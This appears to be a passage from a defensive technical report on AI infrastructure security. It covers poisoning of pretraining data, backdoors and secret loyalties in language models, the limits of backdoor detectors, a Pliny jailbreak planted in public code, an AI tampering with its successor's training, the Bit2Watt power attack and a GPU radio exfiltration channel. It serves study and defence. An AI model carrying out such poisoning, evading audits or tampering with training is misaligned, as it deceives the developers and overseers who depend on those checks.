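Planted text also has to survive the filters that developers apply to web data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated an attacker who posts comments on web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. Software that extracts text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters:

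0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

An attacker trying web pages at random would need about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data. Choosing only crawled pages with comment sections would reduce that to about 6,300. Getting 500,000 documents in would take nearly 13 million such pages, which would be much harder to do unnoticed.

The two 2026 studies found opposite effects of model size. In Hu's experiments, the attack was stronger in larger models. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over another, and the share of that bias left after post-training fell from about 40% at 65 million parameters to under 15% at 709 million. Both findings could be right, because a mild preference and a fixed command may behave differently. Neither team tested a model close to the size of the leading ones.

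### Likely attackers and their routes

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that integrity gets too little attention compared with confidentiality and availability. Besides backdoors, they worry about secret loyalties, in which a model covertly works for someone else's interests in many situations and may need no trigger. They consider secret loyalties the most serious long-term threat, although they judged that models were not yet capable enough to scheme for an attacker, a judgement that could soon be out of date.

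Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers, because states have the motive, the money and a record of attacking industrial systems. Insiders come next, and senior executives deserve particular scrutiny because they can override controls and explain away unusual access. Terrorist groups might try but would probably be limited to crude poisoning of public data. An AI system with goals its developers did not intend could eventually tamper with the training of its successor. Banerjee and Aarne do not count criminal gangs among the main attackers, because ransomware and theft pay better.

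The main routes for tampering are through data. Poisoning pretraining data needs no access to the company, but the attacker can't control which documents get through the company's filters. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator reportedly did this by putting text in public code repositories that later let users bypass the safety rules of DeepSeek's R1 model. Poisoning post-training data usually takes an insider, who can study the filters first and may face fewer checks. If a company trains its models on user feedback, a group of outsiders could also poison that data by repeatedly giving bad answers a "thumbs up".

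Banerjee and Aarne also worry that an attacker could swap the approved model for a poisoned one. They are less concerned about direct edits to the weights, because random damage makes the model's error jump above its logged values. A small, careful edit might not change the error noticeably, but checking the file's hash would reveal either kind of edit.

They recommend securing the systems that build and run models, auditing the data, auditing the finished model, and limiting what a possibly compromised model can do. They consider all four defences underdeveloped. They also want the US government to run exercises in which expert teams try to break into AI companies and poison their models.

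### Recording and screening the data

The first control in the pipeline is a provenance record, which lists each data batch's source, arrival time, and hash, along with every filter or change staff applied. For text written by an AI model, the record should also name the model, because a model trained on that text can pick up a trait from the model that wrote it even when the text has nothing to do with the trait. This is particularly likely if both models share the same base model.

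A provenance record is mainly useful if a data source turns out to be poisoned, because the operator can then find every checkpoint that trained on it and the last one that did not. It can't show that the data is good. The record has to survive an intruder, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, copies in several places, and regular re-hashing of the data.

New data then waits in the isolated staging area that the SL5 draft requires. Thiergart and colleagues also ask operators to record which version of the screening software checked each batch, so that they can scan old data again when the software improves. Attackers may target the screening software too, so staff can test it by planting samples they know to be malicious. If these get through, someone may have tampered with the software.

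Suppose an attack needs n poisoned documents and the filter catches a share c of them. The attacker then has to plant

n / (1 − c)

documents. For an attack that needs 250, a filter that catches 99% raises the number to 25,000, and one that catches 99.9% raises it to 250,000. The larger campaign is easier to spot. But if the same filter wrongly flags one good document in a thousand, a collection of 100 billion documents would produce 100 million false alarms. People could review only a small sample of them.

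The formula also assumes that the attacker has not designed the poison to get past the filter. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

Screening is more promising for the smaller sets of examples used in post-training. Lamerton and Roger (2026, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*) trained models to secretly favour a particular politician, then had another AI model rate 100 random conversations from each training set. When 12.5% of the set was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three with the worst rating was, which would still be enough to start an investigation.

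The same check would almost certainly fail on pretraining data. If documents average 1,000 tokens, Souly's largest models were trained on about 260 million documents, of which roughly one in a million was poisoned. A random sample of 100 would have about a 0.01% chance of containing a poisoned document. It therefore makes sense to screen every post-training example closely and to rely more on trusted sources for pretraining.

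### Two people for every change

Clean data does not protect a model if someone tampers with the training code. A malicious edit can be tiny and may sit in a settings file that few people read, such as the list of data files or the rules for scoring answers. Any change to these files should therefore need a second person's approval before it takes effect. Banerjee and Aarne would apply the same rule to datasets, filters and the release of new models.

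The second approval adds little protection if both reviewers ask the same AI model to check the change. NIST's catalogue of controls suggests rotating the pairs of reviewers, which makes it harder for two people to conspire. With a two-person rule, two authorised people also have to be on call at night, or urgent fixes will wait until morning.

### What a hash and a signature can show

Once a checkpoint exists, the operator can protect it in the same way as firmware. When a training run finishes, software calculates the hash of the checkpoint, and two people sign a short record of the hash, version and date. Their signing keys stay inside secure hardware that the storage administrators cannot reach. When a server later copies the checkpoint, it calculates the hash again and compares it with the signed record.

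| What happened to the checkpoint | Hash matches the record | Signature is valid | What the server does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Loads the right model |
| An intruder changed one weight on Tuesday | No | Yes | Refuses |
| The intruder also put the new hash in the record | Yes | No | Refuses |
| The intruder put back an older signed version and its record | Yes | Yes | Loads an outdated model |
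| Poisoned data gave the model a backdoor before Monday | Yes | Yes | Loads the backdoored model |

A hash and signature detect any change made to a file after signing. They don't detect earlier tampering, so if the model was already backdoored when the two people signed it, it will pass the checks and run on every server. A signed list of the versions currently approved for use is a simple remedy for the problem in the fourth row.

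The operator needs evidence about the training run itself to cover the period before signing. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally have developers save the weights, gradients, random seeds and data for every step, but they recognise that this would take too much storage. Saving the weights of a two-terabyte model after each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes.

If training is exactly repeatable, as ByteDance's is, the operator can save much less. It can keep a full checkpoint every thousand steps and only a 32-byte hash for each step in between. The hashes add up to about three megabytes for the whole run. An auditor can then pick any stretch, rerun it from the previous checkpoint with the approved code and recorded data, and compare hashes. A mismatch would show that someone had altered the code, data or weights.

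### Checking the weights that are in service

Servers rarely run the exact file that came out of training. Engineers often split the weights across many chips and round them to a less precise format to save memory, and both steps change the hash. The conversion therefore has to be repeatable, somebody has to approve it, and its output has to be signed. Each chip's share of the weights can have its own hash. For a two-terabyte model on 72 chips, each share is about 28 gigabytes.

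Checking a model's hash only when it loads would miss later changes in memory, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking models periodically while they are in service. Ideally, the check would run through protected hardware, because an intruder who controls the server could make its software return the expected hash every time. Confidential computing makes it harder to fake the result this way.

The same check should cover the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any user's question. An attacker who can edit those instructions could insert a backdoor's trigger and activate the backdoor for every user, while the weights still matched their signed hash.

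### Why a clean test result is weak evidence

Testers can look for a backdoor by questioning the model, but they usually do not know the trigger. A five-token trigger from a vocabulary of 100,000 could be any of 10²⁵ strings. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, models with a hidden loyalty to one politician encouraged users to take extreme action for that politician in about 70% of the conversations designed to set off the behaviour. Five questioning methods found nothing when the testers did not know who the politician was, even if they knew what set off the behaviour. When they knew the politician, the best result was 17%. Each test used only 30 responses, so a score of zero could hide a true rate of up to about 10%.

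Automated searches do somewhat better. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compared two ways of searching for triggers in six backdoored models. Feeding a model's output back to it found a trigger in 2.16% of tries, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. At the higher rate, about 140 tries would give a 95% chance of finding a trigger. But that rate is an average, and neither method found anything in one of the six models, so a tester who finds no trigger cannot be sure the model is clean.

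Testers with access to a model's weights have more ways to detect backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a detector that flagged all eight backdoored models in its tests. It also reacted to subjects close to the trigger, so testers may not have to guess the trigger exactly. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) caught every backdoor in the study, but its original version also flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. A corrected version addresses this, although its threshold for one family of models is based on a single clean example.

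Other detectors watch a model's internal activity as it processes each input, so they can catch a trigger only when it arrives. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that existing detectors of this kind did well on simple triggers but worse on a model trained to hide its backdoor, and that its proposed method did better on that model.

Small experiments may make all these methods look better than they are. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a multi-year programme by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Statistical tests on weights worked best on small models and much less well on large ones. Working backwards to find the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, but it took a lot of computing. The report calls traditional detection methods obsolete for large language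 models, and concludes that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty without harming the model. It also found that models develop similar weaknesses by accident, for example by associating cows with grass, so a positive result does not prove an attack.

A short calculation shows how little a clean result can tell an operator. If b is the chance of a backdoor before the test and d is the share of backdoors the test catches, then, ignoring false alarms,

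chance of a backdoor after a clean result = b(1 − d) / (b(1 − d) + 1 − b)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model contains a backdoor. A test that catches 17% of backdoors, the best result in Lamerton and Roger's audits, would still leave a 0.83% chance of an undetected backdoor. A test that catches 95% would leave a 0.05% chance, but researchers measure such rates on backdoors they planted themselves. A capable attacker can run the published detectors first and use only a backdoor that passes them, so the detection rate against that attacker may be close to zero.

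Complete records of the data and code are therefore more useful than a clean test result alone, and the operator should still limit what the model can do. The agent in Hu's experiments could do harm only if the computer ran its command, so blocking downloads from unapproved sites would have stopped the attack whatever the trigger was. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying models from several developers and having them check each other's work. That protects well against an insider at one company but less well against poison on the public web, because developers may collect the same pages.

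## Keeping power and cooling running

A model stops running when it loses power or cooling, even if nobody has tampered with its data or weights. An attacker can cause such a loss, but so can an accident. The largest recent loss of data centre load in the United States began with badly tightened bolts on a power line.

### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches a large site at high voltage, and transformers step it down in stages. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the usual route from there. The power passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries take over if the grid fails, and then through distribution units with meters and circuit breakers. Power supplies in the racks convert the alternating current to direct current, and a regulator beside each chip lowers the voltage a final time. Large sites usually build this route twice, so one broken UPS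 does not stop the racks. Both routes may still depend on the same grid, so sites that have to outlast a long outage add generators.

When grid voltage sags, an electronic switch moves the load to the UPS in less than one cycle of the grid's current (about 17 milliseconds at 60 hertz). The UPS batteries then power the servers while the generators start. A server without battery backup can run only on the energy stored in its own power supply, which typically lasts 10 to 20 milliseconds. The GPUs at Fairwater Atlanta have no backup battery, so a dip of 50 milliseconds could stop them unless other storage on the site supplies them.

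The converters along the route hold their output steady. If the incoming voltage falls, they draw more current to deliver the same power:

current = power / voltage

A data centre's power use stays nearly constant when its supply voltage changes. Ji and colleagues changed the voltage supplied to a server room with about 100 GPUs by more than 10%, and the room's power use changed by only about 1%. A 10% fall in voltage therefore raises the current by 11%, which pulls the voltage down a little further. If the voltage dips more deeply, the data centre may disconnect from the grid altogether.

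### How quickly a hall overheats

The time a rack has after its cooling stops depends on how much heat the nearby metal and coolant can absorb:

time = heat capacity × temperature margin / heat output

If the pumps stop, a chip giving off 1,000 watts can heat only the metal plate on top of it and the coolant trapped inside the plate. If those absorb 600 joules per degree, the chip warms by about 1.7 °C a second, so a chip running 30 °C below its temperature limit reaches that limit in 18 seconds.

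If the chillers stop but the pumps keep running, the water in the whole loop absorbs the heat. With 200 litres of water for each 140-kilowatt rack, the water warms by about 10 °C a minute, so a 20-degree margin lasts two minutes. A tank holding 2,000 litres per rack would extend that to 20 minutes. These figures are illustrative, and an operator should measure its own by switching off the cooling in a test hall.

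| What stops | What absorbs the heat | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps | Plate and coolant on each chip | 18 seconds |
| Chillers only | 200 litres of water per rack | 2 minutes |
| Chillers only | 2,000 litres of water per rack | 20 minutes |

Overheating chips slow down and then switch themselves off before they are badly damaged, so the usual result is a stopped job. The most dangerous arrangement is a UPS that powers the chips but not the pumps, because the chips keep producing heat with nothing to carry it away. Pumps use far less electricity than chillers, so an operator can put the pumps on the UPS and leave the chillers off until the generators start.

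Software can help by reducing the chips' power as soon as the cooling fails. At a fifth of normal power, the two minutes become ten. Stored water can also help, but ten minutes of cooling for the 636 MW of computing equipment at Atlanta would take about 4,600 cubic metres, nearly two Olympic swimming pools, if the water can warm by 20 degrees.

### The Virginia event of 22 July 2026

PJM runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, according to Utility Dive. Its territory includes northern Virginia, where Dominion Energy supplies the world's largest cluster of data centres. At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, a wire on one of Dominion's 230-kilovolt (kV) lines pulled out of its metal sleeve and caused a short circuit. According to Dominion's preliminary findings, published with Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), badly tightened bolts caused overheating that led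 to the failure.

The protective equipment worked as designed and disconnected the line within two or three cycles (33 to 50 milliseconds). Many line faults clear by themselves, so utilities set this equipment to reconnect the line automatically. This fault persisted, so each reconnection caused another short circuit and another dip in voltage nearby, about six in 81 seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
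| 07:56:09 | The line trips, reconnects at once and trips again |
| 07:56:10 | The first capacitor banks switch off |
| 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 | Two more attempts to reconnect fail |
| 07:56:33 | First wave: data centres drawing 2,970 MW leave the grid |
| 07:56:45 | PJM's total load reads 96,205 MW, down from 99,984 MW a minute earlier |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | The last two attempts fail, and the line stays off |
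| 07:57:40 | Second wave: another 1,099 MW leaves |

The first wave helped cause the second. Utilities install capacitor banks to hold voltage up when demand is heavy. When nearly 3,000 MW of demand disappeared, the capacitors still connected and the lightly loaded lines pushed the voltage too high. According to PJM, more data centres then reacted to the high voltage by switching to their generators. Automatic protection and operators brought the voltage down by disconnecting capacitors and connecting reactors, which lower voltage.

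The repeated dips may also have played a part. Some data centres disconnect from the grid after three voltage disturbances in a minute. The first wave came three seconds after the fourth dip, which would fit such a setting, but neither PJM nor Dominion has attributed the event to one.

The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM's load fell by only 3,779 MW. Neither company has explained the 290 MW gap. The wave figures include only load that left the grid, whereas PJM's total covers every customer, so any rise in demand during the same minutes would offset part of the loss. Demand normally climbs at that hour of a summer morning, and heaters and many older motors draw more power when the voltage rises. Some data centres may also have come back early. Load in Dominion's own area fell by 3,869 MW.

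The timing does not quite fit either. PJM's lowest marked reading came 55 seconds before Dominion's time for the second wave, yet it already showed a fall much larger than the first wave. The capacitor banks began switching off 23 seconds before the first wave's recorded time, which suggests that load was leaving earlier than the timeline shows. The two sets of figures probably come from meters that report at different speeds, so the size of each wave is less certain than the total of roughly 3,800 MW.

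By 07:56:45, supply on PJM's grid exceeded demand by 3,928 MW, and the grid's frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, above the normal 60. Operators turned generators down and restored the balance in nine minutes, within the 30-minute limit. The data centres returned to grid power within half an hour. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, and customers' servers apparently kept running on backup power.

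### Comparison with 2024 and 2025

Two earlier events in Dominion's area, on 10 July 2024 and 17 February 2025, each removed about 1,500 MW of load, so the 2026 event was roughly two and a half times as large. The 2024 event is better documented. Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems at Amazon Web Services, summarises the official review in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. A lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line, and the automatic reconnections produced six faults in 82 seconds, almost the same pattern as in 2026. During each fault, the voltage nearby fell to 25–40% of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds.

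The reviewers found that the data centres' own equipment had disconnected all of the lost load. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip and stayed off for hours, because counters kept the sites on backup until somebody reconnected them by hand. In 2026 the load came back much sooner, which is some evidence that such counters were not the main cause that time.

The next event could be larger. Dominion's two main data centre clusters in northern Virginia have drawn up to 4,248 MW and 2,186 MW, at different times. Losing both at their peaks would remove about 6,400 MW, two-thirds more than was lost in July. Many sites copied their electrical designs from one another, so one voltage dip can trigger the same response in all of them. A company would not find this common-cause failure by studying only its own buildings.

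### What each side wants from ride-through

Ride-through is the ability of equipment to stay connected to the grid during a short disturbance. A data centre has good reason to disconnect early, because switching to batteries has almost no downside, while one rack that loses power can stop a training job across thousands of chips. The sites that disconnected in July got the protection they had paid for.

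The grid operator needs data centers to stay connected. Generators have to match demand as it changes, and a generator already running at its lowest output cannot turn down further when a large load disconnects. If frequency or voltage goes too high, generators disconnect to protect themselves, so a loss of demand can become a loss of supply. The load disturbs the grid again when it returns. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the Virginia sites "should not disconnect from the grid" for a fault that had cleared normally.

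Data centres also have some interest in preventing a wider blackout, which would leave them running on whatever fuel they had stored. Savalia adds that several grid operators are considering faster connections for customers willing to cut their demand on request, and that few will trust an industry that drops thousands of megawatts without being asked. He also wants utilities to publish how often and how quickly they try to reconnect each line, since data centre engineers need to know the sequence to design for it.

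Staying connected to the grid during a disturbance has drawbacks. The disturbance travels further into the building before anything blocks it. Operators have to install recorders, share their settings with grid planners and test the site with its servers running. Some of the equipment cannot be adjusted, and replacing it may take years. But Brandon Owens, founder of an energy data platform, reports that one industrial site on the Texas Gulf Coast improved how it rides through faults by changing its motor drives and internal controls. Before that, nearby faults had cut its demand by 400 to 700 MW eight times between 2020 and 2023.

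Sharing settings also creates a security problem, because a file showing the voltage at which every campus in a region disconnects would be very useful to someone trying to cause a large power failure. Grid planners should store it as carefully as data centres store their network diagrams.

### Rules in the United States and abroad

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes national reliability standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for very large customers, and all six have since proposed new ones, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). In July, six days before the Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to file standards for computing sites by the end of the year.

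NERC's first reliability standards for computational loads passed their final ballot in October. They would cover sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). An earlier draft started at 20 MW. NERC and PJM each filed proposals with FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). But NERC's first phase deals mainly with connection requirements and the data that sites must give planners. Minimum ride-through limits are not expected until 2027.

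| Place | Time allowed to return to 90% of earlier demand once voltage recovers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2 seconds | In force since 1 August 2026, with many existing sites exempt |
| PJM | 2 seconds in the September draft | Filed with FERC on 16 November, with a proposed start on 16 January 2027 |
| MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest | 1 second | Draft in September |
| United States, through NERC | None yet | Expected in 2027 |
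| Ireland | 0.5 seconds | Proposed, and still under review in August |

*PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) is the source of the times for the three US regions. Under PJM's draft, a site would have to keep drawing its normal power while the voltage stayed close to normal. It could reduce its demand in proportion to a moderate dip, and by as much as it needed in a severe one. Cooling equipment could disconnect if the voltage fell below 35% of normal, which is another reason to keep the pumps on the UPS. A site would also have to stay connected at frequencies from 58.8 to 61.2 hertz, and July's peak was well within that range.

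The draft classifies a dip by its depth and length but leaves open what happens when six arrive in quick succession. Dominion's own rule requires certain large customers to ride through at least six reconnection attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, which is close to what happened on 22 July. Many of the sites that disconnected that day may have been older than the rule, or may have met it and then disconnected because of the high voltage.

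PJM (2026) believes its proposal would have reduced the July event if data centres had followed it. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones within a year of the start date. The deadline for existing sites is the most likely point of dispute, because some of their equipment needs design changes that take several years. Texas avoided this problem by exempting sites that were already running, or had signed connection agreements, before mid-November 2025. The exemption makes the rule easier to meet but leaves the oldest settings in place. Alan Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, cites the first sites built to the Texas standard, which were about to open in November, as proof that firm rules don't have to slow construction. Cooper runs the energy company ON.energy, and sites that have not yet opened are weak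 evidence.

The problem has occurred in Ireland as well as Virginia. Owens lists four losses of Irish data centre demand after faults on 220 kV lines, growing from 74 MW in January 2022 to 387 MW in May 2025.

These rules would also apply to sites without backup batteries. The chips at such a site may lose power in a 50-millisecond dip, and servers take minutes to restart, so the site could not return to 90% of its demand within two seconds. It would need enough energy storage to power the chips through the dip, though only for about a second. Georgia is outside PJM and Texas, so the important date for Fairwater Atlanta is probably when NERC's ride-through limits arrive.

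### The power swings of synchronised training

Grid operators have always relied on customers using power at different times, which Bashir and colleagues call load diversity. Even in a heatwave, air conditioners on the same street switch on and off at different times, so the neighbourhood's peak demand is well below the sum of every house's peak. A training run removes this diversity because its chips work in lockstep.

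If the power demand of N racks swings by s kilowatts each at unrelated times, the combined swing is typically about s × √N, but if the racks swing together, it is s × N. The 636 MW of computing equipment at Atlanta would fill about 4,500 racks of 140 kilowatts each. If each rack's demand moved by 50 kilowatts, an illustrative figure, the site's demand would move by around 3 MW with unrelated swings and 225 MW with simultaneous ones.

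Power demand swings at several speeds. The largest swings follow a job's start or failure and take about a second, too fast for the grid's automatic system for balancing supply and demand, which works over minutes. Smaller swings repeat within every training step, as chips pause for the slowest one and resume. Bashir and colleagues warn that these smaller swings can heat transformers and, at certain frequencies, shake the shafts of turbines at power stations. Replacement turbines and transformers take a long time to arrive, so this wear matters even if nothing fails immediately.

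Ji and colleagues mention three remedies that Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia developed together: software that smooths the work, chips that limit how quickly their own power use changes, and racks that contain energy storage. The simplest software method gives waiting chips pointless arithmetic to keep their power use up. It is cheap to install but wastes electricity. If the chips in the example above wait 10% of the time, filling the gaps uses about 22 MW around the clock.

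Storage wastes less energy. If the site's demand alternates between high and low every second, with a difference of 225 MW, the storage has to supply 112 MW for one second and absorb 112 MW the next to keep the draw from the grid constant. Each swing takes only 31 kilowatt-hours, less than a typical electric car battery holds, but no car battery could deliver that much in a second. Capacitors suit this work because they can release a small amount of energy very quickly.

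The drop in power demand when a job crashes is harder to smooth. If 225 MW of demand disappears for five minutes, storage would have to absorb about 19 MWh. It is more practical to have the chips gradually reduce their power after a crash and raise it at the restart. PJM plans to develop limits in early 2027 on how fast demand may change.

### A tenant who swings the power on purpose

Attackers may be able to cause these power swings deliberately. In July 2026, Ji and colleagues reported that a customer renting GPUs, with no special access, could change the GPUs' power use fast enough to disturb a local electricity system. They called the weakness Bit2Watt.

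The main result concerns a simulated local system of 1 MW in which 90% of the power came through inverters, the electronic converters that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. With 1,000 GPUs under the attacker's control, current distortion reached 46.8%. This figure measures how far the current departs from a smooth wave, and the guideline the researchers used is 13%. Heat in the wiring rises with the square of the distortion:

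extra heat = 0.468² ≈ 22%

The same attack also gave the system a damping ratio of −0.27. A negative ratio means that disturbances grow rather than die away. At −0.27, each swing would be nearly six times as large as the one before until a protective device disconnected equipment. Distortion was still 19.6% with only 10% inverter-based power.

All of those figures assume that 1,000 GPUs change their power draw at the same instant. Real timing errors would weaken the effect. In the most alarming result, also from a simulation, a disturbance to 2% of the load on a model of the European grid cut off about 81% of demand.

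The laboratory measurements were more modest. Ji and colleagues confirmed that individual GPUs can change their power draw very quickly, and they tested the attack on an 8-kilowatt system with six GPUs and simulated solar panels. The servers' power supplies absorbed much of the fastest variation. The UPS turned some of the rest into slower ripples and passed them towards the grid. The ripple on the UPS's internal supply rose from 0.45% to 2.82%, above the limit that ABB, a different manufacturer, suggests for one of its units. Nobody has shown the attack destabilising a real data centre.

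The attacker's GPUs made up about a quarter of the simulated load. A quarter of the chips at Fairwater Atlanta would be about 76,000, which an outside tenant is unlikely to get. A small data centre on a weak local grid is more exposed. So is a large one if an intruder takes over the scheduler or the training software, which already direct every chip.

Ji and colleagues recommend watching for suspiciously synchronised jobs and checking that nobody has altered the training software or the scheduler. They also recommend batteries, capacitors and filters to absorb fast changes in power. They did not test these defences together. In their detection tests, the usual meters were too slow, since a rack meter may report only once a second, and sensors on the power lines did much better. Operators would buy much of the same electrical equipment to smooth the power draw of ordinary training, so they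 have reason to install it however seriously they take this attack.

The same experiments also produced a hidden way to send data out. A receiver near a GPU recovered a 50-bit message from the GPU's radio emissions at 100 bits a second. At that speed, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take under three seconds, while sending a terabyte of model weights would take about 2,500 years. The shielding and filtered power lines in the SL5 draft are therefore worth having to protect encryption keys.

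### Attacks on building and cooling controls

Small industrial computers called controllers run the pumps, valves and chillers, and staff monitor and adjust this equipment from one screen through a building management system. Many controllers use Modbus or BACnet, communication protocols designed decades ago for isolated wiring. In their common forms, these protocols don't require a password, so a controller will carry out commands from any device that can reach it. Controllers become exposed when people later add connections, such as a maintenance company's remote login, a link to the office network or a technician's laptop.

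In January 2024, in freezing weather, intruders disrupted the heating of more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine. The security company Dragos, which analysed the malware and named it FrostyGoop, reported that the attackers had sent Modbus commands to heating controllers, which then took wrong measurements. The intruders had probably entered through an internet-facing router, which the network did not properly separate from the controllers. Repairs took almost two days. Cooling controllers in a data centre work in much the same way, and a hall of AI chips would stop within minutes if its cooling failed.

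The power and cooling controllers need their own network, with no route from tenants, offices or the servers' management network. Maintenance companies can connect through a single gateway that staff open for each visit and then close. The software that schedules AI jobs needs temperature readings, which a one-way link can supply without letting the software send commands back. Each cooling loop should have its own controller, so that one bad command cannot stop every hall.

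Uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs) also need protection, since many have a network connection through which technicians change their settings. An intruder who changed the voltage at which the UPSs disconnect from the grid could make several campuses disconnect at the same time. Operators can keep signed copies of the settings, regularly compare them with the settings on the equipment, and release changes in stages, as they would with software.

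Staff also need to be able to run the plant without its computers. Each pump and chiller should have a switch that bypasses the controller so that a person can run the machine by hand. Crews should practise using these switches and keep offline copies of every controller's program so that they can reload it. Because nobody can reach a pump room in 18 seconds, the equipment must also respond safely by itself when it loses its instructions, with valves that spring open and pumps that keep turning.

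Hardware limits protect equipment from malicious commands that reach it. A pump's drive can have a minimum speed that no network command can change, and a mechanical valve can release excess pressure. Temperature cut-offs should have their own sensors and wiring, because an intruder may show the control room false readings, as Stuxnet did at Iran's enrichment plant.

A cut-off can itself become the target, since someone who fakes a high reading can shut down a healthy hall. Engineers reduce that risk by requiring two of three sensors to agree. If each sensor is wrong 1% of the time, and independently, then

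chance that at least two are wrong ≈ 3 × 0.01² = 0.03%

One sensor alone would be wrong 33 times as often as the three together. This advantage disappears if all three report through the same controller, so each needs its own wire to the cut-off.

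## Recovering training runs and surviving the loss of a site

When a cut-off shuts down a hall, whether or not the shutdown was justified, the training job running there loses any unsaved progress. If a fire or a drone destroys the building, the operator also loses anything saved only there. An operator can estimate both losses in advance, at least roughly, and decide how much to spend on reducing them.

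### How often to save a run

A checkpoint contains the weights, the running averages of earlier gradients, and a record of how far the run has progressed through its data. After a crash, all the chips reload the latest checkpoint and repeat the work done since. In the simplest design the chips also wait during each save, so the time between saves has to balance waiting against repeated work.

Suppose a save takes δ minutes, the run saves every T minutes, and something halts it every M minutes on average. A typical failure comes halfway between two saves and destroys T/2 minutes of work:

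share of time lost = δ/T + T/(2M)

A longer interval shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is smallest when they are equal, at

T = √(2δM)

and the share lost is then √(2δ/M). Engineers call this the Young–Daly rule, after papers from 1974 and 2006.

While Meta was training Llama 3 in 2024, 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours (*MoFa*, 2025). If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 GPUs would have one about every 30 minutes.

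| Time to save | Best interval | Time lost, before counting restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 7.8 minutes | 26% |
| 15 seconds | 3.9 minutes | 13% |
| 5 seconds | 2.3 minutes | 7% |

Nobody knows M exactly, but the rule still works fairly well with a rough estimate. Saving half as often as the rule recommends raises the loss in the first row from 26% to 32%.

Saving a checkpoint in five seconds is hard, though. A model with a trillion weights has a checkpoint of about 12 terabytes, if each weight and its two running averages take four bytes apiece. Writing that in a minute needs 200 gigabytes a second, and writing it in five seconds needs 2,400. *FFTrainer* (2025) notes that the storage network is often slower than the one the chips train on. Many systems therefore copy the checkpoint into other machines' memory, let training continue, and write it to disk in the background.

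Copies in memory disappear when the hall loses power, a particular concern at sites like Fairwater Atlanta, where the GPUs have no backup power. The operator also needs slower, safer copies, and can use the same rule to decide how often to make them. If a hall loses power once a month and saving to disk uses a minute of training time, the best interval is about five hours. A copy in another building protects against fire, which is rarer than a power loss, so making one once a day may be enough.

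Old checkpoints are also worth keeping, because silent corruption or sabotage may go unnoticed for days, and by then the latest checkpoint contains the damage. Keeping one 12-terabyte checkpoint a day for a 90-day run takes about 1.1 petabytes, a small fraction of the storage at a site like Fairwater.

### What restarts cost

The Young–Daly rule leaves out the time a run needs to start again, and on the largest clusters this matters more than the saving. If a restart takes R minutes, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARe*, use a modified interval:

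T = δ + √(δ² + 2δ(M + R))

If a training run fails every 30 minutes, takes ten minutes to restart and takes one minute to save, its productive time is about 60% by their formula. Cutting the save to five seconds raises that to only about 70%.

Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95% to 97% of its time training. At 100,000 GPUs, a failure came every 18 minutes and recovery took up to 10 minutes, which left 44% of the time for training. The smaller job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, the larger job would have failed about every 50 minutes instead of every 18, so the 30 minutes extrapolated from Llama 3 may be too optimistic.

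The ten minutes come from several steps:

- **Finding a replacement machine.** This takes up to five minutes if the whole job goes back to the scheduler, and much less if spare machines stand ready.
- **Reconnecting the chips.** Opening all the connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.
- **The first training step.** It can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step, because the software has to compile code and fetch data.

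Meta divided the job into replicas of several thousand GPUs, each with a full copy of the model. When one GPU fails, only its replica restarts, and the others carry on. Because the weights keep changing in the meantime, the recovering replica copies the latest weights from healthy machines during a step and contributes a gradient of zero for that step. It then receives the same total gradient as the others, so it ends the step with the same weights. The pause for the whole job fell from ten minutes to three, and productive time rose to 80%. Salpekar's team tested the effect on the model's accuracy with only 256 GPUs and extrapolated the results.

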